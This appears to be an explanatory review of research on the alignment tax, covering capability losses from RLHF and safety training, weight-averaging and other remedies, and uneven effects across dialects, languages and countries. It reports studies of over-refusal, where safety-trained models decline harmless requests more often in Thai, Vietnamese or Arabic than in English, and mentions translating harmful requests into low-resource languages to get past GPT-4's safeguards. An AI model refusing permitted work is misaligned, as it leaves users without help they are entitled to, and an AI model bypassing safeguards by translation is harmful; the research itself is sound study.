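Readers of the essay disagreed about what counts as alignment. One commenter pointed out that RLHF rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together. The commenter expected a model trained only for helpfulness to be at least as capable, so harmlessness would still carry an alignment tax. Another argued that alignment is a tax whenever the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere, even if it brings some improvement.

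The first objection affects how to read nearly every number in this literature. An assistant trained to be helpful and harmless may show a negative tax when compared with a base model, but a positive one when compared with an assistant trained only to be helpful. The second comparison is often more relevant to a pluralistic tax. For example, a company in Nairobi that wants a model with local values will start from a working assistant, so the baseline will already include the usefulness gained from RLHF.

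### Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF

OpenAI's remedy requires a model's original training text, which most developers who adapt a model don't have. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for methods that work without it. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose training text is public, so that they could also test OpenAI's approach.

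The team first trained the model to follow instructions. In each round of RLHF, the model wrote 32 answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the team trained the model on the chosen answers. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept getting worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. A short training run might therefore have shown gains in common sense but losses in reading comprehension and translation.

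The team compared several remedies, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. All of them reduced the tax but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. If a weight was 0.2 before and 0.6 after, an equal mix sets it to 0.4. Averaging happens after training, so a developer can try many mixes without retraining the model.

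One explanation is that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and a blend can use both sets. The models should have most in common in their early layers, which handle basic features such as word meanings, and averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues then used a different mix for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model trained with DPO, this raised reading comprehension scores from 37.5 to 38.9, translation scores from 36.6 to 37.2, and the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to its own from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and Lin and colleagues note that some tax remained.

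Adding original training text beat averaging only on reading comprehension. The team's largest sample contained 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the full training text, and they suspect it covered some abilities thinly. The same problem could affect a low-resource language. If Swahili makes up a tiny part of the original text, a random sample will contain very little of it and will mostly protect English.

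### Reasoning lost to safety training

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have had some of the largest reported losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using two versions of the data. One put a short fixed thought before each refusal, and the other used SafeChain, an existing dataset with long chains of thought.

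| s1.1-32B | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals took about ten minutes on eight high-end chips. It made the model very safe but lowered its reasoning score by 30.9 points, to below where it was before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

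Training on a thousand examples with a short fixed thought may have taught the model to stop reasoning early, which would make it fail hard problems even if it hadn't lost its mathematical ability. Results from two other reasoning models fit the idea that unfamiliar data does more damage. A DeepSeek model lost 15.2 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, after training on the short refusals, but only 1.0 after training on SafeChain, whose answers came from a closely related DeepSeek model. The third model, LIMO, lost 8.1 points with SafeChain and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

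These losses came from a deliberately simple method that used SFT on refusals alone and did nothing to preserve reasoning. Later methods are more careful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that draws its safety examples from an existing reasoning model and another that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples, with rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the loss in its definition, saying that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". The results from Anthropic's large models are hard to reconcile with "inevitably", though the survey is right that earlier remedies usually left a small loss.

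### Removing the harmful part of each update

Sun and colleagues try to prevent forgetting during safety training. Their method uses a small set of examples for each of a few chosen skills to measure which weight changes would affect those skills. It then removes those changes from every safety update and applies the rest.

In the two-weight example, the old skill depends only on the first weight. The method would leave that weight alone and raise the second by 0.4. The old error would stay the same, and the new error would fall by 1.6 instead of 2.5. Safety training makes less progress per step, but it no longer damages the protected skill. In a real model the protection is approximate, because the directions that matter shift as the weights change. The team therefore remeasured these directions every 5 steps during DPO and every 30 during SFT.

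The method was tested on two models that already followed instructions, with 10,000 safety examples and about 200 reference examples each for helpfulness and truthfulness. The table shows some of the results after SFT followed by DPO. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions, and StrongReject measures how well it resists harmful requests.

| Model and test | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With the new method |
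|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrongReject | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, IFEval | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MMLU | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, StrongReject | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |

The method recovered nearly all of Qwen's lost ability to follow instructions and more than half of Llama's, but it made Llama somewhat less safe. Qwen's MMLU score was also 1.5 points lower than after ordinary safety training. Ordinary training had lowered MMLU scores by only about 2 points or less, but it lowered IFEval scores by 12 points in one model and 24 in the other, so a study that used MMLU alone would have missed most of the tax.

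In an experiment with DPO on Qwen, reference examples of helpfulness alone did little for SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Examples of truthfulness restored most of that score but lowered IFEval, and using both kinds gave the best balance. In a comparison using SFT, training with reference examples took 2 hours 56 minutes. Ordinary safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes, and mixing in 10,000 general examples instead took 4 hours 5 minutes.

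### How little these studies tested other languages

None of these experiments compared the tax across languages. Ouyang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both tested French-to-English translation, but French is a high-resource language, so even a precise measurement of its tax would be weak evidence about the tax in Swahili or Yoruba. Ouyang and colleagues also tried instructions in other languages but did not score the answers. Bai and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Sun and colleagues tested capabilities on standard benchmarks with no breakdown by language.

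The same gap affects the remedies, because a developer who checks only English scores could choose a mix of old and new weights that restores English without noticing a loss in Swahili. The method of Sun and colleagues may be the easiest to adapt, because 100 to 200 examples were enough to protect a skill in their DPO tests. Speakers of many low-resource languages could write that many good examples in a few days, whereas finding billions of words of training text may be impossible. This work has not yet tested whether a few hundred Swahili examples would protect a model's Swahili.

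## How alignment changed open models across dialects, languages and countries

Testing claim A requires scores from before and after alignment for more than one group of users. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports such scores for nine open models with about 7 billion weights each. Two were the base models Llama 2 and Mistral. Four were chat models: Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 DPO, built from Llama 2, and Zephyr and Starling, built from Mistral. The other three were the versions of Tülu, Zephyr and Starling after SFT but before preference tuning. Meta did not release the equivalent version of Llama 2 Chat, so the team couldn't separate the effects of the two stages for that model.

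The team could measure how much each stage changed the scores. But the models came from several developers who used different data and methods, so the team could not vary one factor at a time to find the cause.

### A guessing game in three kinds of English

The dialect test used transcripts of a word game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player describes a secret word without saying certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. In one American game, the clues include a company whose symbol is a bitten fruit, and the answer is Steve Jobs. The language model read each transcript until just before the correct guess and had to supply the answer.

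The base models rarely succeeded in any dialect. Llama 2 was right about 5% of the time and Mistral about 8%. SFT raised Mistral's scores by large but varying amounts. The table shows the gains in points for the two SFT models that became Zephyr and Starling after preference tuning.

| SFT model | American English | Nigerian English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
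| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Before alignment, the scores for the three dialects were about 1 point apart. Afterwards the gap was as large as 17.1 points. All three groups had a negative tax, meaning their scores rose, but the gap grew because the American score rose the most. OpenChat's gains differed by 16 points (36.3 − 20.3), which, added to the starting gap of about 1 point, accounts for the gap of about 17.

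Preference tuning changed the models much less than SFT did. It raised Zephyr's American score significantly, but none of Starling's changes were significant. *DiaLLM* (2026), which adapted newer models to English dialects, also found that SFT produced most of the change, while preference methods produced small and inconsistent shifts.

The base scores may be too low to show gaps between dialects that existed before tuning. A base model that hasn't learned to answer a question will fail in every dialect, even if it understands American English better than Nigerian English. SFT may have both revealed and widened such a gap. The transcripts also come from different conversations, so some groups may have given harder clues.

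Alignment did not always help most with American English. Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American English and 2.4 in Nigerian English. Qwen1.5, from Alibaba, at first seemed to get worse after alignment because the test limited answers to ten tokens, which the chat model used up explaining its guess. With a limit of 100 tokens and the right chat format, its scores rose, and it did best in American English.

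### Reading comprehension in nine languages

Ryan and colleagues used two reading tests. Belebele has 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages, with the same questions in every language. In TyDiQA, a model must extract the answer to a question from a passage. The team ran both tests in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu.

On Belebele, alignment significantly raised scores in most languages and did not significantly lower any. Developers mostly intended these models as English assistants, so the gains in other languages were a side effect. Tülu improved most in English.

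The TyDiQA results were more mixed. Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. Bengali scores fell in all four chat models, by 12.7 points for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7 for Zephyr, 8.2 for Tülu and 0.8 for Starling.

The SFT data probably explains some of this. The team ran language-detection software on Tülu's 1.3 million examples and found that 13.1% were not in English, although Tülu's developers intended the data to be English. Most of the other languages came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. UltraChat, the dataset behind Zephyr, was 99.9% English. Tülu's data had only 71 examples in Bengali, about 0.005% of the total, and UltraChat had none.

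Tülu's Bengali score fell on TyDiQA but rose on Belebele, so scarce Bengali data can't fully explain the drop. A model that had lost much of its Bengali should have done worse on both. Tülu may have become more likely to paraphrase an answer or switch to English, which would lower its score only on tests like TyDiQA, where it had to write out the answer. InstructGPT's scores also fell most on tasks of that kind.

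Later experiments varied the SFT data directly. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) ran SFT 220 times on translated versions of the same mathematics and software tasks. Adding just one other language to the English data improved results in both English and other languages. Adding more languages helped low-resource languages most, while scores in high-resource languages levelled off. *Multi-SFT* (2026) found that tuning on its multilingual data gave better results on multilingual tests than a more English-heavy baseline for seven of nine models. The baseline scored modestly higher in English, also for seven of the nine.

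### Agreement with opinion surveys

For opinions, Ryan and colleagues took 245 survey questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered. They recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer and compared it with the share of people who chose that answer in each country:

*similarity = 1 − ½ · [D(P, M) + D(Q, M)]*

P is the model's set of probabilities, Q is the country's set of shares, and M is the average of the two. D(P, M) is the sum of p · log(p/m) over the possible answers, where p and m are an answer's values in P and M. With base-2 logarithms, the similarity is 1 if P and Q are identical and 0 if they have no answers in common.

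On one question in the survey, 16% of Americans, 14% of Germans and 86% of Jordanians called drinking alcohol morally unacceptable. The formula gives a similarity of about 0.99 between the American and German answers and 0.62 between the American and Jordanian ones. A model that matches American opinion on this question will therefore also match German opinion, but not Jordanian opinion.

The team then subtracted each country's similarity from that of the United States. Positive numbers in the table show how many percentage points closer the model was to American opinion than to that country's.

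| US lead over | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

Every model in the main comparison was closer to Nigerian than to American opinion before alignment, and closer to American opinion afterwards. Alignment did not significantly change how much closer the models were to American opinion than to German or Australian opinion. Yi also moved towards American opinion relative to Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion, even though a Chinese company had aligned it.

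These shifts are fairly small, and because they are changes in opinion, they are not an alignment tax in the narrow sense. A lead can also grow either because a model has moved closer to American opinion or because it has moved away from the others. The questions were in English, and Rystrøm and colleagues also found that models leaned American in English but mostly not in Danish or Dutch.

A more recent comparison suggests that the direction in which alignment shifts a model depends on the developer. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models put a person's own preferences ahead of cultural norms. Alignment moved Llama towards personal preferences and Qwen slightly the same way, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards cultural norms.

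### Biases in reward models

A biased reward model is an obvious possible cause of the uneven effects. Starling's developers had published their reward model, so Ryan and colleagues could test it. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and wrote a standard answer to each with a blank for the country's name. The reward model scored every answer with each of 181 countries in the blank. The team then ranked the countries by score, reversing the order for questions about something bad.

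On average, the reward model ranked the United States above 99.4% of the other countries, behind only Morocco. For the countries in a 2023 Gallup poll, its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with that of American adults.

The language model that Starling's developers trained with these rewards did not learn the reward model's ranking of countries. Ranking countries by the probability the language model assigned to each answer gave an order close to the original Mistral's, with little in common with the reward model's. This is probably because a reward model affects training only through the prompts it scores, so its ranking of countries has little effect if few of those prompts ask for opinions about countries.

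A base model's preferences can survive tuning even when the data addresses them more directly. *Aligning to What?* (2025) translated 74,806 examples from Anthropic's preference data into African American English and trained a model on them with DPO, but most of the model's existing bias remained.

Inaccurate rewards could matter more than biased opinions. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated about 2,900 test cases into 23 languages. Each case has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model should score the better answer higher. Compared with English, accuracy fell by an average of 3% for general chat models acting as judges, and by more than 8% for dedicated reward models and models trained with DPO.

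The spread between languages was sometimes much larger. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French, but that of a 13-billion-parameter Tülu model ranged from 57.5% in Persian to 73.6% in German. Suppose each comparison moves a model one step, in the right direction if the reward is correct and in the wrong direction if it isn't. Then 100 comparisons would move it a net 47 steps or so in the right direction in German (73.6 − 26.4), but only 15 in Persian (57.5 − 42.5). The same amount of training would teach the model about a third as much in Persian, but it would do worse than before only if accuracy were below 50%.

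The 23 languages don't include Swahili or Bengali, so results from them can't test the claim that reward models do no better than chance in low-resource languages. The bias may not always favour English. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compared the scores that eight automatic judges gave to the same answers in different languages, and its title describes higher scores in lower-resource ones. If every answer in a language got the same bonus, it would cancel out when training compared only answers in that language, but it would matter if the model sometimes answered in the user's language and sometimes in English.

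Reward models are also less accurate on some dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite 1,843 test cases from what they call White Mainstream English into African American Language. All 17 reward models they tested were less accurate on the rewritten cases, by an average of 4 points, and the drop was significant for 12. One model correctly chose a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but chose the answer that gave the PIN away when the same question left out "is".

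Even when a prompt was in African American Language, all 17 reward models gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English. But that test relied on rewriting software, which makes some unnatural sentences. On text by human writers the results were mixed, with slightly more models scoring African American Language higher than scoring it lower. Not all speakers want a chatbot to imitate them, either. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

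In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in training by following ten families of open models through each stage of alignment. Replies moved towards standard English for nearly everyone, though the models could still write in dialect. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 almost never used features of African American English by default, but when asked to, it used them at 57% of the rate found in real text.

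The team also measured how DPO changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety of English and one in standard English. After adjusting for how probable each reply had been beforehand, DPO was more favourable to matching British or Australian spelling than to matching African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, in all ten families. The analysis the team had planned in advance showed a clear effect in only two.

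In a further experiment, Kou and colleagues added 60,000 preference pairs to the DPO data of a small OLMo model, with the better reply in African American English or Singlish. A control run added the same number of pairs in standard English. Without extra pairs, the model scored 59.1% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. It scored 57.9% with the dialect pairs and 58.2% with the standard English pairs, so most of the 1.2-point drop came from the additional training and about 0.3 points came from the dialects. The experiment concerns dialect, not values, but it has the kind of control needed to test claim B. The dialect pairs also caused some dialect features to appear in replies to users who wrote standard English.

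### Reinforcement learning in one language or many

Newer training that rewards answers a program can check also produces unequal gains. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on logic and mathematics puzzles, with a separate run for each of eleven languages and one run that mixed them all. The table shows the average gain, in points, on new examples of the same puzzles for runs that rewarded reasoning in English.

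| Language of the training puzzles | English test | Telugu test | Swahili test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| All eleven | 23.8 | 22.6 | 20.7 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 18.7 | 32.2 |

Every figure in the table is a gain. English training favoured English over Swahili by 8.6 points, mixed training cut the difference to 3.1, and Swahili training reversed it. The inequality therefore came largely from the choice of training language.

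The Qwen3 models that had already been through alignment got much worse at hard mathematics, a task outside the training data. Averaged over the eleven single-language runs, the 4-billion-parameter version lost 15.7 points in the language it was trained on and 20.7 in other languages. Training on English puzzles mostly avoided these losses. Some Qwen3 models also did much worse on tasks with English content after training in Swahili or Telugu. In these cases, training in other languages reduced performance more than training in English did, though the training used puzzles rather than values.

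In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) describe a single run at the company Gnani.AI that trained a model for English and eight Indian languages, using rewards for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and computer tasks that were mostly in English. On XQuAD, another test of finding answers in a passage, the score rose by 11.7 points in English and fell by 19.3 in the Indian languages. Many other scores in Indian languages improved, with one general-knowledge exam rising by 21.8 points. As with Bengali in TyDiQA, scores fell most when the model had to extract an answer and write it in the right language.

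Raj and colleagues trained a second model from the same starting point, adding tasks in Indian languages and a reward for answering in the right script. Reading scores recovered and rose well above their earlier level. But the second model scored 63.3% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 77.3% for the first model and 66.7% before reinforcement learning. Programming scores followed the same pattern. The team changed several parts of the training at once, so the added Indian-language tasks may not have caused these drops, even though the results look like a trade-off between languages.

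Some of these large gains are also weak evidence of improved ability. The first model's mathematics score rose by about 35 points, almost entirely because it put its final answer in the required box 92% of the time instead of 55%. The accuracy of its boxed answers barely changed. If alignment teaches a required format better in English than in Swahili, the gap between the two languages' scores can grow even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

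### Preference data in many languages

*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024), an early large test of multilingual preference tuning, gave encouraging results. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues started with Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that had been through SFT in 23 languages but no preference tuning. They trained versions of it on four sets of prompts: three of 50,000 (one in English, one in five languages and one in 23) and one of 230,000 in 23 languages. GPT-4 Turbo compared each version's answers with the original model's. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, so a positive number means improvement.

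| Training method and data | English | Average of 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | 18.5 | 2.7 |
| DPO, 23 languages | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| DPO, 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, English only | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, five languages | 25.0 | 18.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 23 languages | 16.0 | 16.0 |

With English-only DPO, nearly all of the benefit went to English. Spreading the same number of prompts over 23 languages improved the other languages but reduced the gain in English, and a larger dataset removed that trade-off. With reinforcement learning, training on five languages improved even English more than training on English alone. The English results come from 200 test prompts, so differences of several points may be due to chance.

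Dang and colleagues also looked for what they called a multilingual alignment tax. On a translated version of MMLU, the score rose from 48.2 to 48.5 after DPO and fell to 48.0 after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems in several languages, it fell from 36.6 to 36.1 after DPO and 35.1 after reinforcement learning. These changes are tiny compared with the improvement in open-ended answers. But Aya's developers had trained it specifically for these 23 languages, so the result may not extend to languages that a model has had little training on.

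Later work has found both gains and losses. *mR3* (2025) used a multilingual reward model to tune a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO. The tuned model's win rate rose from 39.1% to 45.2% across languages and from 49.1% to 57.3% in English, so the gains were again unequal. *Pragyaan* (2025) tuned two models on new preference data for ten Indian languages. One of them, Krutrim-2, did at least as well as before on 60.4% of test prompts and worse on 29.9%.

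*Language Chain in Alignment* found the clearest losses. It translated 3,000 English preference pairs into each of five languages and trained three models, once for each language, on the translations and the English originals. GPT-5 compared each model's answers after DPO with the same model's answers after SFT alone. The table gives the win rate after DPO, where 50% would mean no change.

| Model | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Swahili | Bengali |
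|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.5 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 38.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.4 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 47.0 | 36.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.1 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 27.3 | 24.6 |

All three models improved in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean and got worse in Swahili and Bengali. Their English improved even in the runs that made their Swahili or Bengali worse. Every language had the same number of preference pairs, so a shortage of preference data can't explain the losses. The paper attributes them to unstable training when a model has a weak grasp of the language. Poorer translations into Swahili and Bengali could also have contributed.

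The next method tested uses English as a guide. For each prompt, the model learns to rank four answers in this order: the good one in the user's language, the good English one, the bad one in the user's language and the bad English one. With Llama 3, this raised the win rate to 62.2% in Swahili and 55.7% in Bengali. Mistral was about even, at 52.0% and 48.6%. Llama 2 still got worse in both languages, at 43.7% and 36.8%, so the method may depend on how well a model already handles the language.

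## Safety training measured language by language

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb or file a false insurance claim. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests only because they sound dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal, or answer harmless requests in less detail. If either happens more often in Thai than in English, safety training reduces the model's usefulness more for Thai speakers, and claim A holds for this part of alignment.

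Most research on safety in other languages examines whether models answer harmful requests, not whether they refuse harmless ones. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety behaviour learned in English carries over unreliably to other languages. In a 2023 experiment they describe, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. On that evidence, speakers of low-resource languages might get fewer needless refusals, because the safeguards are triggered less often in their languages.

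Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, report the reverse. Their abstract says users of other languages "consistently" lose more helpfulness to safety training than English speakers do, but their results support this for only two of the four models they tested.

### Comparing a model with and without its safety behaviour

Yoon and colleagues controlled for the language gap by comparing each model with a copy whose safety behaviour no longer worked. If a model writes poor Thai, its copy probably does too, so any difference in helpfulness between them should come from the safety behaviour.

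An assistant trained only to be helpful would be a better comparison than a base model, but companies rarely release one.

The main measure is the Safety Cost. For a language L,

*Safety Cost in L = how often a judge prefers the copy without safety behaviour*

*extra cost in L = Safety Cost in L − Safety Cost in English*

The models were Llama 3.3 70B from Meta, Gemma 3 27B from Google, and Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B from Alibaba. Every test prompt was meant to look sensitive but be harmless, because ordinary questions rarely trigger safety behaviour. One example is a question about how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. The team drew 100 prompts from each of three collections: XSTest, OR-Bench, and OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts are the closest to the line between harmless and harmful. GPT-4o translated them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and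 Thai, which made 1,800 items including the English originals.

GPT-5-mini judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It chose from five verdicts, ranging from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with a tie in the middle. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese each checked just under 100 of these comparisons. They gave the same verdict as the judge about 77% of the time, and when both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88 to 93% of the time. The study has no such check for Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai. A second AI judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages in the same order on a smaller sample and found slightly smaller differences from English.

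### Safety Costs in six languages

The table gives each model's Safety Cost, averaged over the three collections. The Qwen3 figures are for the mode in which it answers without reasoning first.

| | Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 54.7 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 44.1 |
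| Korean | 53.9 | 40.6 | 37.6 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 48.9 | 40.9 | 38.6 | 45.0 |

Yoon and colleagues give the safety-trained model's win rate as 100 minus the Safety Cost, which works only if a tie counts as half a win for each side. The Safety Cost therefore includes ties as well as comparisons the safety-trained model lost. If the copy without safety behaviour wins 20 comparisons out of 100, loses 40 and ties 40, the Safety Cost is 40 (20 wins plus half of the 40 ties). Below 50, the safety-trained model is the more helpful one on balance. The actual scoring also takes account of how clear each win was.

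By this measure, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 were more helpful with their safety behaviour than without it in all six languages. Their extra penalties in other languages therefore reflect a smaller advantage over the copy without safety behaviour. Speakers of those languages did not get worse answers overall from the safety-trained model.

Part of that advantage probably comes from damage to the copies. Gemma's copy averaged 62.2 on ordinary multilingual tests, compared with 66.0 for the original. In English, its answers were typically about 30% shorter than the original's, while in the other languages they were about the same length. A judge that scores fuller answers higher would mark the copy down especially in English, making the English Safety Cost look low.

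Yoon and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the pairs of similar length, about two thirds of the total. Gemma's average extra cost fell from 19.3 points to 13.3, and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to 8.0. They also repeated the comparison on 300 ordinary requests that should not trigger safety behaviour. Gemma's extra cost on these was 6.2 points, about a third of its size on sensitive-looking prompts, and Qwen2.5's was close to zero. Most of the extra cost for these two models therefore seems to come from safety behaviour. Chinese on Qwen2.5 is an exception. Its extra cost was higher on ordinary requests (7.1 points) than on sensitive-looking ones (5.6), so safety behaviour doesn't explain it well.

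For Llama, the average extra penalty was 0.6 points, and it disappeared when the answers were similar in length. With 300 prompts per language, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that Llama does relatively well in Thai because Meta officially supports it. But official support does not seem to be enough, because Meta also supports French, and Llama's Safety Cost in French averages 60.4 in the appendix, about 10 points above English and the highest for any language on this model. The appendix also covers Ukrainian, which had Gemma's largest extra cost, at about 27 points. The paper counts Thai and Ukrainian as low-resource languages, but both have far more text online than Yoruba, so the study can't show what happens in languages with very little data.

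### Refusals and less helpful answers

Refusals account for most of the extra alignment tax on OR-Bench-Hard. Gemma refused 22% of the prompts in English, 33% in Korean, 37% in Chinese, 41% in Thai, 46% in Arabic and 53% in Vietnamese. Its copy refused none. Some of these refusals may have been correct. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had another AI judge review OR-Bench, and it classified about 20% of the prompts as harmful. But harmful prompts don't explain why Gemma refused the same prompts more than twice as often in Vietnamese as in English.

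Refusals explain much less of the extra cost on the ordinary version of OR-Bench. Gemma refused 1% of those prompts in English and 5 to 8% in the other five languages, yet its extra costs ranged from about 17 to 26 points. Most of the extra cost must therefore come from prompts that both versions answered.

In one example, a user asked how to test whether security cameras work. Qwen2.5 listed ten steps. Its copy listed fourteen, adding checks of camera movement and alarm connections, and a reminder to keep records. The judge slightly preferred the longer list. The two answers would have scored the same in a study that counted only refusals.

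Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 categorize the judge's reasons for preferring one answer over another. Practical detail and breadth of coverage came up most often, followed by accuracy and clarity. The researchers conclude that safety training suppresses detail and precision. The evidence for that is weak, because the categories describe why an answer won, whether or not the safety-trained version wrote it. The safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma won more often than they lost, so many of the labels probably describe their strengths.

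### Weaker protection and a larger loss

A larger loss of helpfulness might be acceptable if it came with better protection. Yoon and colleagues tested this with MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and had GPT-4.1 decide whether each answer was unsafe. They define the Safety Gain as

*Safety Gain = % unsafe without safety behaviour − % unsafe with it*

For Gemma in English, this is 83.8 − 5.4 = 78.4 points. A language suffers a "double penalty" if its Safety Gain is lower than the English one and its Safety Cost is higher. According to the paper, this applies to most non-English languages. But in the appendix figures for the five main languages, only nine of the 20 combinations of model and language meet both conditions: three for Llama, two for Qwen2.5, four for Gemma and none for Qwen3.

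Some of the nine double penalties are marginal or misleading. Thai on Qwen2.5 counts as one because its Safety Gain was 56.8 points, compared with 59.4 in English. Yet the safety-trained model was safer in Thai, giving unsafe answers to 3.2% of the harmful prompts, compared with 6.7% in English. The gain was smaller because the copy without safety behaviour was less harmful in Thai to begin with.

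Llama had the clearest cases of weaker protection, giving unsafe answers to 16.2% of harmful prompts in Vietnamese and 15.2% in Arabic, about twice the English rate of 7.9%. But its extra costs in those languages were only 1.8 and 4.6 points. Gemma's extra costs were much larger, but its rate of unsafe answers stayed within 3 points of the English rate in every language. So the two penalties did occur together, but they were not both large in any of these models.

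### Qwen3 and the word "consistently"

Qwen3's Safety Cost was higher in English than in any of the other five languages. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety behaviour that hardly engages outside English. A model that doesn't react to a sensitive-looking prompt won't refuse it or hold back detail, so the lower cost in the other languages would be a sign of poor protection.

The figures support only part of this explanation. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful prompts in both English and Thai, 3.5% in Chinese and 10.2% in Korean, so its safeguards mostly did engage. Its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, which the team recorded in reasoning mode, fit the explanation better. Qwen3 refused 17% of those harmless prompts in English, 10% in Thai and 9% in Korean, but 22% in Chinese. If the two modes behave alike, Qwen3 did better in Thai than in English, because it was equally safe and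 refused fewer harmless prompts.

The result also seems to depend on whether Qwen3 is in reasoning mode. The appendix has a second set of Safety Costs for the model, apparently from that mode. In that set, Chinese was about 6 points above English and Thai about 2 above, while Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean were still below English.

Yoon and colleagues then trained two models themselves, an approach that avoids any damage from disabling safety behaviour. They started both from the base model Qwen3 8B and trained them on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. They also included 20,000 more multilingual instructions with no safety content for one model and 20,000 English safety examples for the other.

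| | Safety Cost, newly trained pair |
|---|---|
| English | 57.9 |
| Chinese | 41.5 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 |
| Arabic | 41.4 |
| Thai | 39.5 |
| Average of the four other languages | 41.6 |

The team left out Korean because these small models often produced broken Korean text. The safety-trained model was less helpful than the other model in English but more helpful in the other four languages. The safety examples were all in English, so they may have taught the model caution mainly in English. They may also have contained better-written answers than the multilingual instructions they replaced. Because the two sets differ in language as well as content, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of safety.

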